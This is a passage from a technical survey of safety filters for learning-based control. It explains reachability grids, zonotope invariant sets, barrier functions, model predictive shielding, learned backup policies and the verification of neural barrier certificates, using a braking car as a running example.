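Grid error makes a hard guarantee difficult. Weekly and Bayen compared their program with the standard library on a pursuit problem with four state variables. At default settings, their program computed an unsafe set 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than the library's. The difference came from ordinary numerical choices about how strongly to smooth the solution and how to extend it beyond the edge of the grid. When both programs made the same choices, their results agreed to within 0.6 per cent. Such schemes provably converge to the true set as the grid becomes finer, but on any particular grid the computed boundary may lie on either side of the true one. A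 designer who wants a proof therefore has to bound the error and keep that much extra distance from the computed unsafe set.

### Invariant sets made of zonotopes

One can also describe a set of states by its shape instead of listing its points. The zonotopes that described disturbance sets in the previous section are well suited to this. In symbols, a zonotope is

{ c + Gλ : every entry of λ lies between −1 and 1 },

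where c is the centre and the columns of the matrix G, called generators, are the directions with their lengths. If the model is linear, s′ = As + Ba + d, the next states of a zonotope form another zonotope. The program multiplies the centre and the generators by A, shifts the centre by Ba and appends the generators of the disturbance set.

Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, define a robust control-invariant set by three conditions on a single time step. For every state in the set, each action that the safety function accepts must

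- bring the system back into the set by the end of the step;
- keep it in the safe set throughout the step;
- be one that the actuators can deliver.

The middle condition covers what happens between two measurements. A drone at 20 m/s moves 2 m in 0.1 s, so two consecutive measurements could both show it in a harmless position even if there is a wall 1 m thick between them. If all three conditions hold for one step, induction extends them to all later steps, so a finite calculation proves safety for unlimited time.

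Grid methods compute the unsafe states and keep the rest, which generally does not work for zonotopes. A zonotope is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and what remains after removing a convex set is usually not convex. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling (2019)* therefore computes the safe set directly. It uses a convex program, an optimization problem in which every local optimum is also global, to scale zonotopes so that they contain only states that control can keep safe against the worst disturbance. The resulting set may leave out some safe states.

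During operation, φ has to decide whether the zonotope of possible next states lies inside the invariant set. Krasowski and colleagues describe the invariant set by its flat faces, as all states with Cs ≤ q, where each row of C and entry of q stands for one face. The zonotope lies inside if and only if

Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q,

where the bars make every entry positive and 1 is a column of ones, so that the product adds up each row. The left-hand side is the furthest that the zonotope extends towards each face.

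Suppose the invariant set is a square from −1 to 1 in both directions, and the possible next states form a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.2) and generators (0.3, 0) and (0.1, 0.2). The zonotope extends to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 on the right and to 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4 at the top. It is further from the other two sides, so it fits inside the square and φ returns 1. If a gust adds a disturbance generator (0.15, 0), the zonotope extends to 1.05 on the right and φ returns 0. An action that moved the centre 0.05 to the left would pass. With a linear model, the centre depends linearly on the action, so each face of the invariant set gives one linear inequality that permitted actions must satisfy.

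Krasowski and colleagues used the test for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, but report that converting a zonotope from generators to faces takes too much computation in higher dimensions. A zonotope with m generators in n dimensions can have up to 2 × (m choose n − 1) faces. With two generators per variable, the maximum is 1,584 faces for six variables, about 336,000 for ten and about 262 billion for twenty.

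Instead of using the faces, a program can look for a witness, which is short evidence that one zonotope lies inside another. One kind of witness writes the centre and each generator of the inner zonotope as a combination of the outer one's generators. If the absolute values of the coefficients on each outer generator add up to at most 1, the inner zonotope fits. For the square, whose generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1), these sums are again 0.9 and 0.4. Finding a witness requires solving a linear program, but checking one requires only multiplication and addition. A zonotope can fit without having a witness of this kind, so the test may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

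Programs that compute reachable sets use rounded numbers, and nobody has formally verified any of those that use zonotopes, so a rounding error or a bug could make an unsafe set look invariant. Hellwig and colleagues therefore use a fast program to compute the set and the witnesses, and then have the theorem prover KeYmaera X check them by exact logical rules. An error in the fast program can make the check fail, but it cannot produce a false proof.

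A zonotope can only approximate the car's safe states, because its edges are straight and the safe states lie above a curve, gap = v²/(2b), where b is the full braking deceleration of 6 m/s². Suppose a single straight edge runs from standstill at the obstacle up to 20 m/s. For full braking to keep the car above this edge at every speed, the edge must rise by 20/6 = 3.33 m for every 1 m/s, which is the slope of the curve at top speed. The edge then requires a gap of 66.7 m at 20 m/s, twice the true 33.3 m. Two edges reduce this to 50 m, four to 41.7 m and ten to 36.7 m. Adding generators gives the zonotope more edges and makes it less conservative, but it also makes the calculations larger. A single zonotope cannot represent a set that bends around an obstacle, however many generators it has, because zonotopes are convex and such a set is not.

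### Barrier functions and sums of squares

A barrier function describes an invariant set by a formula. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)u, where u is the control. (Many vehicles and robots have this form, in which the control enters linearly.) A barrier function h(s) is at least 0 on the invariant set and negative outside it, and for every state in the set there must be a permitted u with

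∇h·(f + g u) + α(h) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. Because α is increasing and α(0) = 0, h must not fall on the edge of the set, where h = 0. Inside the set, h may fall, and it may fall faster the further the system is from the edge. If α(h) = γh, h can at worst decay exponentially towards 0 and never crosses it.

The plain margin h from the previous method will not do as a barrier function. The car's gap shrinks at the rate v whatever the brakes are doing at that moment, so the condition would not contain u, and the controller would have no way of satisfying it. A function that works is the gap minus v²/(2b), the value V that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability found. It changes at the rate −v − vu/b, where u is the acceleration, so the condition becomes

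u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s and a gap of 36.0 m, h is 2.67 m. With γ = 10 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 2.0 m/s², as in the step-by-step calculation at the start. With γ = 1 per second, it must brake at 5.2 m/s², and could accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the gap were at least 60 m. A designer can therefore lower γ to make the safety function intervene earlier and more gradually. Because the controller acts only every 0.1 s, h could fall below zero in one step if γ were above 10.

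Checking the condition takes almost no time because it is a single linear inequality in u. Finding h is hard, and Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles make it especially difficult.

If f, g and h are polynomials, the requirements on h say that certain polynomials must not be negative in certain regions. That is hard to prove in general, but a sum of squares can never be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². Sum-of-squares programming looks for a way to write a polynomial as

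p(s) = z(s)ᵀ Q z(s),

where z(s) lists all products of the variables up to half the degree of p, and Q is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Any such Q can be turned into a sum of squares. Finding Q is a semidefinite program, the matrix version of a linear program, and standard software can solve it.

The coefficients of h can be unknowns in the same program as long as the conditions are convex in them. In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) credit this convexity with making the search tractable for polynomial systems. If the program must also find the controller, unknown coefficients multiply each other and the conditions are no longer convex. Engineers then usually alternate between fixing the controller to solve for h and fixing h to solve for the controller, with no guarantee of success. A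 failed search does not show that the system is unsafe, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares and a barrier function may exist only at a higher degree.

Since checking a candidate function is easier than finding one, the candidate may come from any source. In *BarrierBench*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) had language models suggest functions and used automatic solvers to check them formally. They used the opposite sign, so their function B must be at most 0 on every starting state and positive on every unsafe one, and it must not increase from one step to the next. In one of their examples, the state (x, y) moves to (−0.01y, 0.01x) at each step, the starting states lie in a rectangle up to (0.4, 0.55), and the unsafe states begin at (0.45, 0.6). The suggested function, x² + y² − 0.5, is at most about −0.04 on the starting states and at least 0.06 on the unsafe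 ones, and it decreases at every step because the state moves towards the origin.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of 100 systems with one to eight state variables from a single prompt, and 90 when it could also look up similar solved problems and revise its suggestions after failed checks. GPT-4o solved 17 from a single prompt and 46 with the added help. Newer models would probably do better. The success rate may still overstate how well the method would work on real machines, because at least one of the controlled systems has no limit on its inputs. Such a system can be easier to keep safe, as the braking car would be if its brakes were unlimited.

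A zonotope can also supply the barrier function h. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions (2025)* uses scaled copies of an invariant set. In the square from the containment example, the state (0.5, 0.2) lies on the edge of a copy half the size, so h can be set to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 there. A condition on the scale factor at the next step then limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the full-size set, without requiring a search for polynomials.

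### The arithmetic of dimension

Storing V on a grid with 100 points per variable takes 4 × 100ⁿ bytes for n variables. In a sum-of-squares certificate of degree 6, z lists all products of up to three variables, so the matrix Q has (n + 3 choose 3) rows and columns. Storing a zonotope requires only its centre and generators.

| State variables | Grid with 100 points per variable | Side of the matrix for degree 6 | Numbers in a zonotope with three generators per variable |
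|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 kB | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 400 MB | 35 | 52 |
| 6 | 4 TB | 84 | 114 |
| 10 | 400 exabytes | 286 | 310 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁴⁰ bytes | 1,771 | 1,220 |

On a grid with 100 points per variable, a computer with 100 times as much memory can handle only one more variable. Model checking on cells has the same problem. With 100 cells per variable, a few billion states are enough for four variables but not five.

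In *OptimizedDP*, Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) solved a Hamilton–Jacobi reachability problem with six state variables on a desktop processor. An older, widely used toolbox could handle five variables but not six. Krasowski and colleagues (2022), citing a review from 2018, state that the method is infeasible for more than four, but that limit was already out of date. OptimizedDP took 0.56 seconds for three variables with 100 points each, 19 seconds for four with 60 points each, and 24 hours for six with 25 points each. Bui and colleagues consider six the practical limit for a computer with 32 GB of memory. The six-dimensional grid was coarse. If 25 points covered car speeds from 0 to 40 m/s, the stopping distances at 20 m/s and at the next point up would differ by almost 6 m.

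Since then the speed has improved far more than the number of variables. Weekly and Bayen's program solves a four-variable problem on a single workstation graphics card in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, and in 0.22 seconds with 51. Earlier applications typically spent minutes to hours computing each set and then stored it. A robot that can recompute the set many times a second can respond to a change in the wind or a new obstacle. But halving the grid spacing in four dimensions requires 16 times as many points and time steps half as long, so the work increases 32-fold. Weekly and Bayen write that their method has a "4D ceiling" and that they "only move the constants", meaning that they speed up the computation without changing how quickly the work grows with the number of variables.

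Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Contract2Reach* for systems with 13 and 40 state variables. Such an approximation needs separate verification before it can support a proof.

The size of a sum-of-squares problem grows only as a power of n, but it still grows fast. For a polynomial of degree 6 in 20 variables, Q has about 1.6 million independent entries, and there are 230,230 coefficients to match. A standard solver needs a square matrix with one row per coefficient, which takes about 420 GB at 8 bytes per entry, compared with about half a gigabyte for ten variables. A full barrier problem contains several such conditions. Taheri and colleagues therefore describe the method as limited in most cases to polynomials of low degree.

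Linear systems with convex sets allow far larger calculations. In *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes*, Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024) considered a linear system with 100 state variables. In under 15 seconds on a standard computer, they computed states from which control can steer the system to a target within 20 steps despite the disturbance. If the target is control-invariant, control can keep the system safe forever from any of these states. Constrained zonotopes add linear equations between the entries of λ, so they need not be symmetric and can describe any bounded convex set with flat faces.

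Yun and colleagues state that ten state variables are difficult for earlier provably safe methods. This is therefore plausible for nonlinear systems, but ten variables are not a limit for linear ones. Most robots are nonlinear, but a linear model can still cover one if the disturbance set includes the approximation error, which grows with distance from the linearization point.

### Splitting or simplifying the system

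Weekly and Bayen recommend decomposition, among other tools, for systems with more than four state variables. Decomposition means dividing a system into parts with fewer variables and computing a safe set for each. Two cars in separate lanes, each with its own obstacle, have four state variables between them. One grid for both would need 100 million points, while two separate grids need 20,000 in total. Splitting the grid loses nothing here because neither car affects the other.

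Most systems do not divide into independent parts. If one part affects another, each part's calculation can treat the other's influence as a disturbance. The guarantee remains valid, but it also covers behaviour that the two parts would never produce together, so φ rejects more actions.

A decomposition can be unsafe if its parts share an actuator. A car's tyres, for example, provide the grip for both braking and steering. Suppose they can accelerate the car at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, and the car needs to brake at 8 m/s² to stop in time and accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² to take a bend. Separately computed safe sets for braking and steering would both contain this state, but the tyres cannot provide both accelerations at once. A safe decomposition has to divide the grip beforehand, for example into 5.66 m/s² each, since 5.66² + 5.66² ≈ 8². The braking distance from 20 m/s then rises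 from 25 m to 35.4 m, even on a straight road.

Instead of splitting the system, an engineer can leave out variables and enlarge the disturbance set to cover their effect. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results on small benchmarks to carry over to real machines because engineers often reduce a complicated machine to a small model with a disturbance term. But enlarging the disturbance set can greatly reduce the number of states that can be verified as safe, as it did with the brakes that took a moment to grip.

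A third possibility is to use the full model and a simple one together, as in the six-variable problem that Bui and colleagues solved. An underwater vehicle in waves follows a path from a planner that considers only its position. The long calculation runs once, in advance, and bounds how far the waves can push the vehicle from the planned path. The planner can then treat every obstacle as larger by that bound, so a new arrangement of obstacles does not require a new calculation. The drawback is that the vehicle cannot use narrow passages. With a bound of 0.5 m on either side, it can enter only those at least 1 m wider than itself, even on a calm day when it would have followed the path almost exactly.

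## Checking each action during operation

The methods of the previous section compute the safe states for every situation the system might meet. During operation, a program can check only the current situation, such as a car travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 36.5 m ahead. It predicts what happens if the car takes the proposed action and then brakes until it stops. The action is safe if the car is predicted to stop before the obstacle.

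Another advantage of checking during operation is that the check only has to consider the obstacles present at the time (Bastani, 2019, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*). To compute safe states in advance for a robot that will work in many different places, an engineer must include the positions of walls, trees and other obstacles in the state, and each obstacle adds variables.

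### Predicting with sets

Krasowski and colleagues describe a check that covers every disturbance. The program

1. computes the reachable set after the proposed action;
2. continues the prediction through a failsafe manoeuvre, such as full braking;
3. checks that all the predicted sets lie in the safe set;
4. checks that the last one lies in a terminal set, a small control-invariant set that the designer has proved safe beforehand.

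For the car, the terminal set contains the states in which it stands still without touching the obstacle. A drone could use hovering.

Suppose the brakes deliver between 5.2 and 6.8 m/s², and the policy again proposes to accelerate from 20 to 20.2 m/s. After one second of braking, the car's speed is between 13.4 and 15.0 m/s, and it has travelled between 16.8 and 17.6 m while braking. By the time it stops, it has travelled between 30.0 and 39.2 m. Adding the 2.01 m of the first step to the longest stopping distance gives a required gap of 41.2 m, which matches the braking formula. The program doesn't use that formula, so it can also calculate these ranges for a robot that has no such formula, typically with zonotopes.

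The sets usually widen as the prediction gets longer, and with a nonlinear model the program's approximation errors widen them further. Bastani warns that such errors can compound so quickly that verification fails even when the system is safe. He is writing about verification in advance, but long predictions during operation have the same problem.

The prediction still has to be long enough for the manoeuvre to finish. If the program predicts only 3 s ahead and the brakes deliver 6 m/s², braking can reduce speed by at most 18 m/s. No action at 20 m/s would pass the check, even if the next obstacle were a kilometre away.

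### Why the last verified plan remains available

Every successful check produces a complete plan, consisting of the proposed action followed by the failsafe manoeuvre. The program stores this plan until a later check succeeds.

Suppose the brakes reliably deliver 6 m/s² and the gap is 36.5 m. The policy's acceleration passes the check because the car is predicted to stop 0.49 m before the obstacle. A tenth of a second later, the car is doing 20.2 m/s, the gap is 34.5 m, and the policy selects acceleration again. Accelerating and then braking to a stop would take 36.7 m, so the check fails and the car follows the next step of the stored plan, which is to brake. The first check computed this braking from the same state, so nothing needs recomputing. The rest of the plan is still available at the following step, and it still ends 0.49 m before the obstacle, where the car can remain stopped.

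Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. The same argument holds with disturbances, because the predicted sets included the system's current state. The policy resumes control as soon as one of its actions passes the check, so a failed check rarely leads to a complete stop.

The system responds in the same way whether the new check failed because the action is dangerous, because this manoeuvre cannot prove that a safe action is safe, or because the computer did not finish in time. Bastani therefore allows a time limit after which the check returns a negative answer. Krasowski and colleagues add that in complex, time-critical situations a failsafe controller is the only feasible replacement, because computing the whole set of verified actions takes too long. A slow computer reduces performance but does not make the system unsafe, provided that the stored plan takes over on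 time. The program must also start each check early enough, and from the state predicted for the end of the check, since a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m during a check that takes 0.1 s.

The stored plan is no longer guaranteed to be safe if the system leaves the predicted sets, for example because the road is icier than the model allows, or if an obstacle appears where the road was assumed to be empty.

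### Searching for a backup plan

A fixed manoeuvre can prove only what that manoeuvre can achieve. Model predictive control searches for a plan instead. At every step it optimizes a sequence of future actions, carries out the first and then repeats the calculation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this into a predictive safety filter for reinforcement learning. Leaving out the uncertainty, such a filter solves

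minimize |u₀ − a|² over the actions u₀, …, u_{N−1},

where a is the policy's proposal. The predicted states must follow the model and stay in the safe set, the actuators must be able to deliver every action, and the state after N steps must lie in the terminal set. If some acceptable plan begins with a, the minimum is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter executes the closest action from which an acceptable plan exists.

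Such a search can find that the car should steer. At 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, the car can no longer stop in time. If its tyres can accelerate it sideways at 6 m/s², it can move 2 m to the side in 0.8 s while travelling 16 m forwards. Straightening takes another 0.8 s and 2 m more width. If the next lane is empty, the car can then stop there, so the plan ends in the terminal set.

Checking each action requires solving an optimization problem at every step. For linear models with convex constraints, the problem is convex and quick to solve, and Bastani notes that earlier work on a closely related method focused on such models. With a nonlinear model, a solver may miss a plan that exists or take too long to find it. In either case, the system can fall back on the stored plan.

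The filter can also fail to find a plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can cause this and put the system at risk. They add a second optimization problem that always has a solution because its constraints are soft, meaning that they can be violated. Its solutions drive the system back towards the states in which the original filter works. This helps after the guarantee has failed but does not undo the failure, so a car that has come half a metre too close to an obstacle may still hit it.

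### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's model predictive shielding replaces the search with a simulation. The program simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to N steps of a backup policy. If the simulated system stays in the safe set until it reaches a set of states known to be safe, the learned policy may act. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

The backup policy has two parts. An equilibrium policy keeps the robot near a state of rest, such as standing upright, and must be proven to do so forever. A recovery policy brings the robot there from elsewhere, and without this second policy the robot could never leave its states of rest.

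The recovery policy needs no proof and can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the program simulates what the network would do before relying on it. If the network would fail, the check fails too, so a poor recovery policy makes the shield more conservative but not unsafe.

One simulation is enough only if the model is exact and deterministic. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) states that guaranteeing safety is generally impossible with random disturbances. For example, no backup policy can handle every gust of wind if gusts can have any strength, however improbable. If the disturbances are bounded, reachable sets can replace the single simulated trajectory.

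*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of conservatism. These methods judge the policy's action by whether the backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose the policy is about to steer around the obstacle 30 m ahead, and the backup policy can only brake in a straight line. A tenth of a second into the swerve, braking would still end in a collision, so model predictive shielding rejects the swerve although it is safe.

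A method named gatekeeper avoids this by trying several switching times to find the longest period the policy can safely act before the backup takes over. After about 1.7 s the car has straightened out in the empty lane, where it can brake safely, so gatekeeper accepts the swerve. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone wherever model predictive shielding does. Its disadvantages are the extra simulations, which can run in parallel, and its dependence on the longest switching time it tries. The stored plan also includes some of the policy's future actions, so if training changes the network during those 1.7 s, the program must keep the old version until the plan is complete or a new one passes.

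Filters that intervene only at the last moment can also perform badly. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that a robot may oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their shield checks the policy several steps ahead. If it finds an unsafe action, it simulates safe alternatives to find the one with the best long-term reward. In small grid worlds, even short predictions could be enough to find the best path, while longer ones take more computation.

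### Backup barrier functions

Switching between two policies can make the motion jerky. A backup barrier function makes smaller corrections. It starts from a base set, which plays the part of the terminal set, and a backup policy. For a state s, the program simulates the backup policy for T seconds and computes

h(s) = min( smallest safety margin during the simulation, margin inside the base set at its end ).

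The states with h(s) ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set, because the backup policy can keep the system there. Nobody computes the shape of this implicit set, but one simulation determines whether a given state belongs to it. Kim and colleagues note that the set equals the base set when T is zero and grows as T increases.

For the braking car, the gap is smallest at the end of the simulation, where it equals the current gap minus v²/(2b). This is the barrier function from the previous section, and here the simulation produces it automatically.

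The filter must also compute how an action would change h. It does this using sensitivities, which measure how much the simulated future changes when the current state changes slightly. If the car at 20 m/s is 1 m closer to the obstacle, it stops 1 m closer. If it is slightly faster, it stops v/b = 3.33 m closer for each extra metre per second. Combining the two effects gives the rate at which h changes, and the barrier condition then limits the acceleration as before.

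There is generally one such inequality for each safety requirement at each checked moment of the simulation, plus a few for the base set. If the control enters the model linearly, all the inequalities are linear in the action. Finding the closest permitted action is then a quadratic program, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. A solution always exists when the state is inside the implicit set, because the backup policy's action satisfies every inequality.

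### Learning the backup policy

Yun and colleagues observe that hand-designed backup policies usually recover only a small part of the states that could be kept safe. Their method, PS2-RL, learns the backup policy first, then the task.

The method begins with a certified base set, a small ellipsoid around an equilibrium, and a linear controller that keeps the system inside it. The ellipsoid must be small enough to lie in the safe set and to keep the controller's commands within the actuators' limits. For a quadrotor under a 3 m ceiling, the chosen equilibrium is hovering at 2 m, and the ellipsoid reaches up to 2.49 m.

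Reinforcement learning then trains the backup policy to reach the base set. A run receives a reward of β^k if it arrives safely after k steps, with β slightly below 1, and zero if it leaves the safe set first or never arrives. The best policy therefore reaches the base set safely from every state where this is possible, and does so as quickly as it can. This training enlarges the implicit invariant set, but the proof depends only on the base set and the simulation.

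In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed and a second network learns the task. Its last stage is a projection layer, which solves the quadratic program and outputs the permitted action closest to the network's proposal. The layer is differentiable, so training can calculate how a change in the network would affect the corrected action. The task network therefore learns to propose actions that remain useful after correction.

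Yun and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two tasks with target paths designed to leave the safe set. In the first, a unicycle model with three state variables (sideways position, speed and heading) had to follow a wave that reached 2.5 m to either side, in a lane that extended only 1.8 m each way. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables (three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation) had to fly a vertical loop with a full flip, and the top of the loop was 0.5 m above the ceiling.

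They trained every method with 10 random seeds and evaluated each policy in 1,000 episodes. The errors below are root-mean-square distances from the target path, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

| Method | Safe episodes, unicycle | Sideways error | Safe episodes, quadrotor | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
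| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL (barrier function without a backup) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian (cost budget) | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO (cost budget) | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

A vehicle that stays in the lane cannot have zero sideways error. One that followed the wave perfectly and stayed at the lane's edge whenever the wave went beyond it would have an error of about 0.35 m, so 0.53 m is quite close to the best possible. The high-penalty policies also had a perfect record on the unicycle, although nothing guaranteed it.

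The learned backup accounts for much of the improvement over the hand-designed one. Recoverability is the share of tested states from which the backup reached the base set safely within 2 s. On the quadrotor, the learned backup raised it from 60 to 84 per cent, and near the ceiling from 35.5 to 69.3 per cent. The tested states came from around the planned manoeuvre because a grid over all ten variables would have been far too large.

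The 97.8 per cent for model predictive shielding is surprising, because Bastani proved the method safe. Yun and colleagues tentatively attribute the rare violations to chattering, in which the shield switches abruptly and repeatedly between policies at the edge of the lane. But the proof holds however often the shield switches, provided the simulation is exact and the episode starts in a state known to be safe. The starting states may be part of the explanation, because Yun and colleagues selected them by simulating PS2-RL's backup policy, while the shield used a separately trained recovery policy that may have been unable to recover from some of them. In such a state, their version of the shield applied the equilibrium controller without a guarantee of safety.

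When the projection layer was removed after training from the quadrotor policy that tracked the loop best, the quadrotor broke through the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by 0.49 m on average, because the network had learned to rely on the layer instead of avoiding the ceiling itself. When the layer was added to a policy trained without it, every episode was safe. Training with the layer in place reduced the tracking errors by a further 41 to 45 per cent.

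### Where the cost went

On a single graphics card, training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the unicycle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor, while training the task policy took 4.35 hours and 12.75 hours, respectively. Training the task policy only improves performance, because the layer makes even an untrained task policy safe. This guarantee assumes an exact, deterministic model.

A decision took 0.34 ms for the unicycle and 0.62 ms for the quadrotor. Adding two walls to the ceiling raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the decision time to 0.82 ms, still only about 4 per cent of the 20 ms between decisions. All 10,000 episodes with the walls were safe. But the timings come from a data-centre graphics card, and a small drone would have to carry a less powerful computer.

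As the number of state variables n grows, computing the sensitivities takes the most computation. The straightforward method multiplies n × n matrices at each simulation step, so the work grows with n³. Going from 10 to 20 variables multiplies the work by 8, whereas a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁰ times as many points. Yun and colleagues expect that a more efficient method could reduce the growth to n², but they tested no system with more than ten variables.

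A longer prediction requires more computation for each decision, because every additional simulated moment adds inequalities. A shorter prediction requires less but certifies fewer states. For example, the unicycle's base set lies around a speed of 5 m/s, its brakes deliver at most 5 m/s², and the standard prediction covers 1 s. A unicycle driving straight down the middle of the lane at 12 m/s is safe, since the safety requirements do not limit its speed. But no backup policy can certify this state, because the unicycle can slow only to 7 m/s within a second.

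With a 1 s prediction, the learned backup policy certified about 33 per cent of the states in the region Yun and colleagues examined, compared with 23 per cent for the hand-designed one. They also trained a backup policy with a 3 s prediction and compared the states it certified with the largest possible safe set, which Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can approximate for a system with three variables. At 5 m/s, the certified states covered 98 per cent of that set. The quadrotor's backup policy could not recover 16 per cent of the tested states, but nobody knows how many of those another policy could have recovered, because the same comparison is impractical with ten variables.

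## Learning a safety function and verifying it afterwards

Storing the value function V of the ten-variable quadrotor on a grid would take 400 exabytes. A neural network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 4,929 parameters, which take about 20 kB, and ten more inputs would add only 640 parameters. The safety function φ can use such a network just as it would use an exact V or barrier function h, but it is difficult to establish that the network's values are correct.

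### How a network learns the function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability supplies an equation for V, so the network can be trained without a list of correct values. The training program draws random states, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It samples only a tiny fraction of the states and relies on the network to generalize to the rest.

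The network's own output appears on both sides of the equation, so an error at one state can spread to others. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) limits this by learning V backwards from the end of a fixed-length task. At the last step, V equals the safety margin, so it doesn't need to be learned. The method learns V for a short stretch before the end, then freezes that network and uses it as the reference for the stretch before that.

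The program must also find the agent's best action and the worst disturbance. If both enter the model linearly, the best choice in continuous time is always an extreme one, such as full braking. The program therefore tries the two extremes of each control in turn and compares the values of the resulting states. With 79 controls this takes 158 evaluations, whereas trying every combination of extremes would take about 6 × 10²³. A second network learns to imitate these choices. Before freezing each stretch, the program simulates the learned policies and uses the results to correct the values, giving extra weight to states that the network wrongly classifies as safe.

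Barrier functions need no such recursion. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) first trains a network to return positive values for sampled safe states and negative values for unsafe ones, then adds a penalty wherever a sampled state violates the barrier condition.

### Why a small average error proves nothing

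Suppose a network approximates the car's barrier function, the gap minus v²/(2b) with b = 6 m/s², for speeds up to 40 m/s and gaps up to 200 m. The network's values are exact except when the speed is between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s and the gap is between 30 and 33 m, where they are 3 m too high. This region covers less than 0.04 per cent of the states, so the average error is only about 1 mm.

A car at 20 m/s with a gap of 33.5 m has to brake almost as hard as it can. If it holds its speed for another 0.1 s, the gap shrinks to 31.5 m. The true value there is −1.8 m, but the network returns +1.2 m, so the safety function accepts the action. Even with full braking after that 0.1 s, the car hits the obstacle at 4.7 m/s.

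Randomly chosen states rarely fall in the patch, but a trained policy may go there often. Rewards are usually higher for arriving sooner, so training steers the policy towards states where the safety function permits faster driving, including those where it does so by mistake.

Trained networks do contain such errors. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) checked 24 barrier functions trained with a published method and found that seven were wrong. One of the test systems has six state variables that all shrink towards zero, so it can be shown by hand that any ball around the origin is an invariant set. Two of the four networks trained for this system were still wrong.

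### Conditions that must hold everywhere

To prove that a learned barrier function is correct, a program has to verify two conditions:

- h is negative at every state outside the safe set;
- at every state where h is at least 0, some permitted control satisfies the barrier condition.

The program can't check every state individually, because there are always others between the ones it has checked, so it needs to prove that the conditions hold across whole regions. One option is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Here it searches for a state that violates one of the conditions, and if it proves that none exists, h is correct. But the solver has to work with the network's exact formula, including the nonlinear function in every neuron, which becomes very slow even for networks of modest size.

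### Bounding the network region by region

Vertovec and colleagues replace the exact formula with linear bounds. Their method works for several kinds of neuron. The simplest, the ReLU, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input y lies between −1 and 3 throughout a region, the output lies between 0 and the line ¾(y + 1). The program finds two such lines for each neuron and carries them through the network layer by layer. This procedure, called linear bound propagation, produces two linear functions of the state that enclose the network's output everywhere in the region.

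The barrier condition also contains the gradient ∇h, for which the standard procedure gives no bounds. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product with one factor for each layer, and a product of two varying quantities p and q is not linear. But if p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, so

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀,

and the right-hand side is linear. Vertovec and colleagues apply bounds of this kind from layer to layer, and also to the products of the gradient with the model's equations. They obtain a linear function that never exceeds the left-hand side of the barrier condition. A linear function takes its smallest value at a corner of the region, so if it is at least 0 at the corners, the condition holds throughout.

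Over a large region, the bounds are often too loose to decide whether the conditions hold. The program then splits the region in two and checks each half separately, a method called branch-and-bound. For example, the car's barrier function contains the curve v²/12. Between 0 and 20 m/s, a straight line that bounds this curve from above is up to 8.3 m too high. Splitting the range into two equal parts, each with its own line, reduces the largest error to 2.1 m, and four parts reduce it to 0.5 m. Most splits occur where h or the left-hand side of the barrier condition is close to zero, and coarse regions are enough elsewhere.

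Vertovec and colleagues verified six networks for systems with two to four state variables, using a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The fastest verification took 1.7 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal needed more than ten minutes for the same network. Their method verified the largest network, with 512 neurons, in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The slowest verification took 36 minutes and required three million regions, although the network had only 128 neurons.

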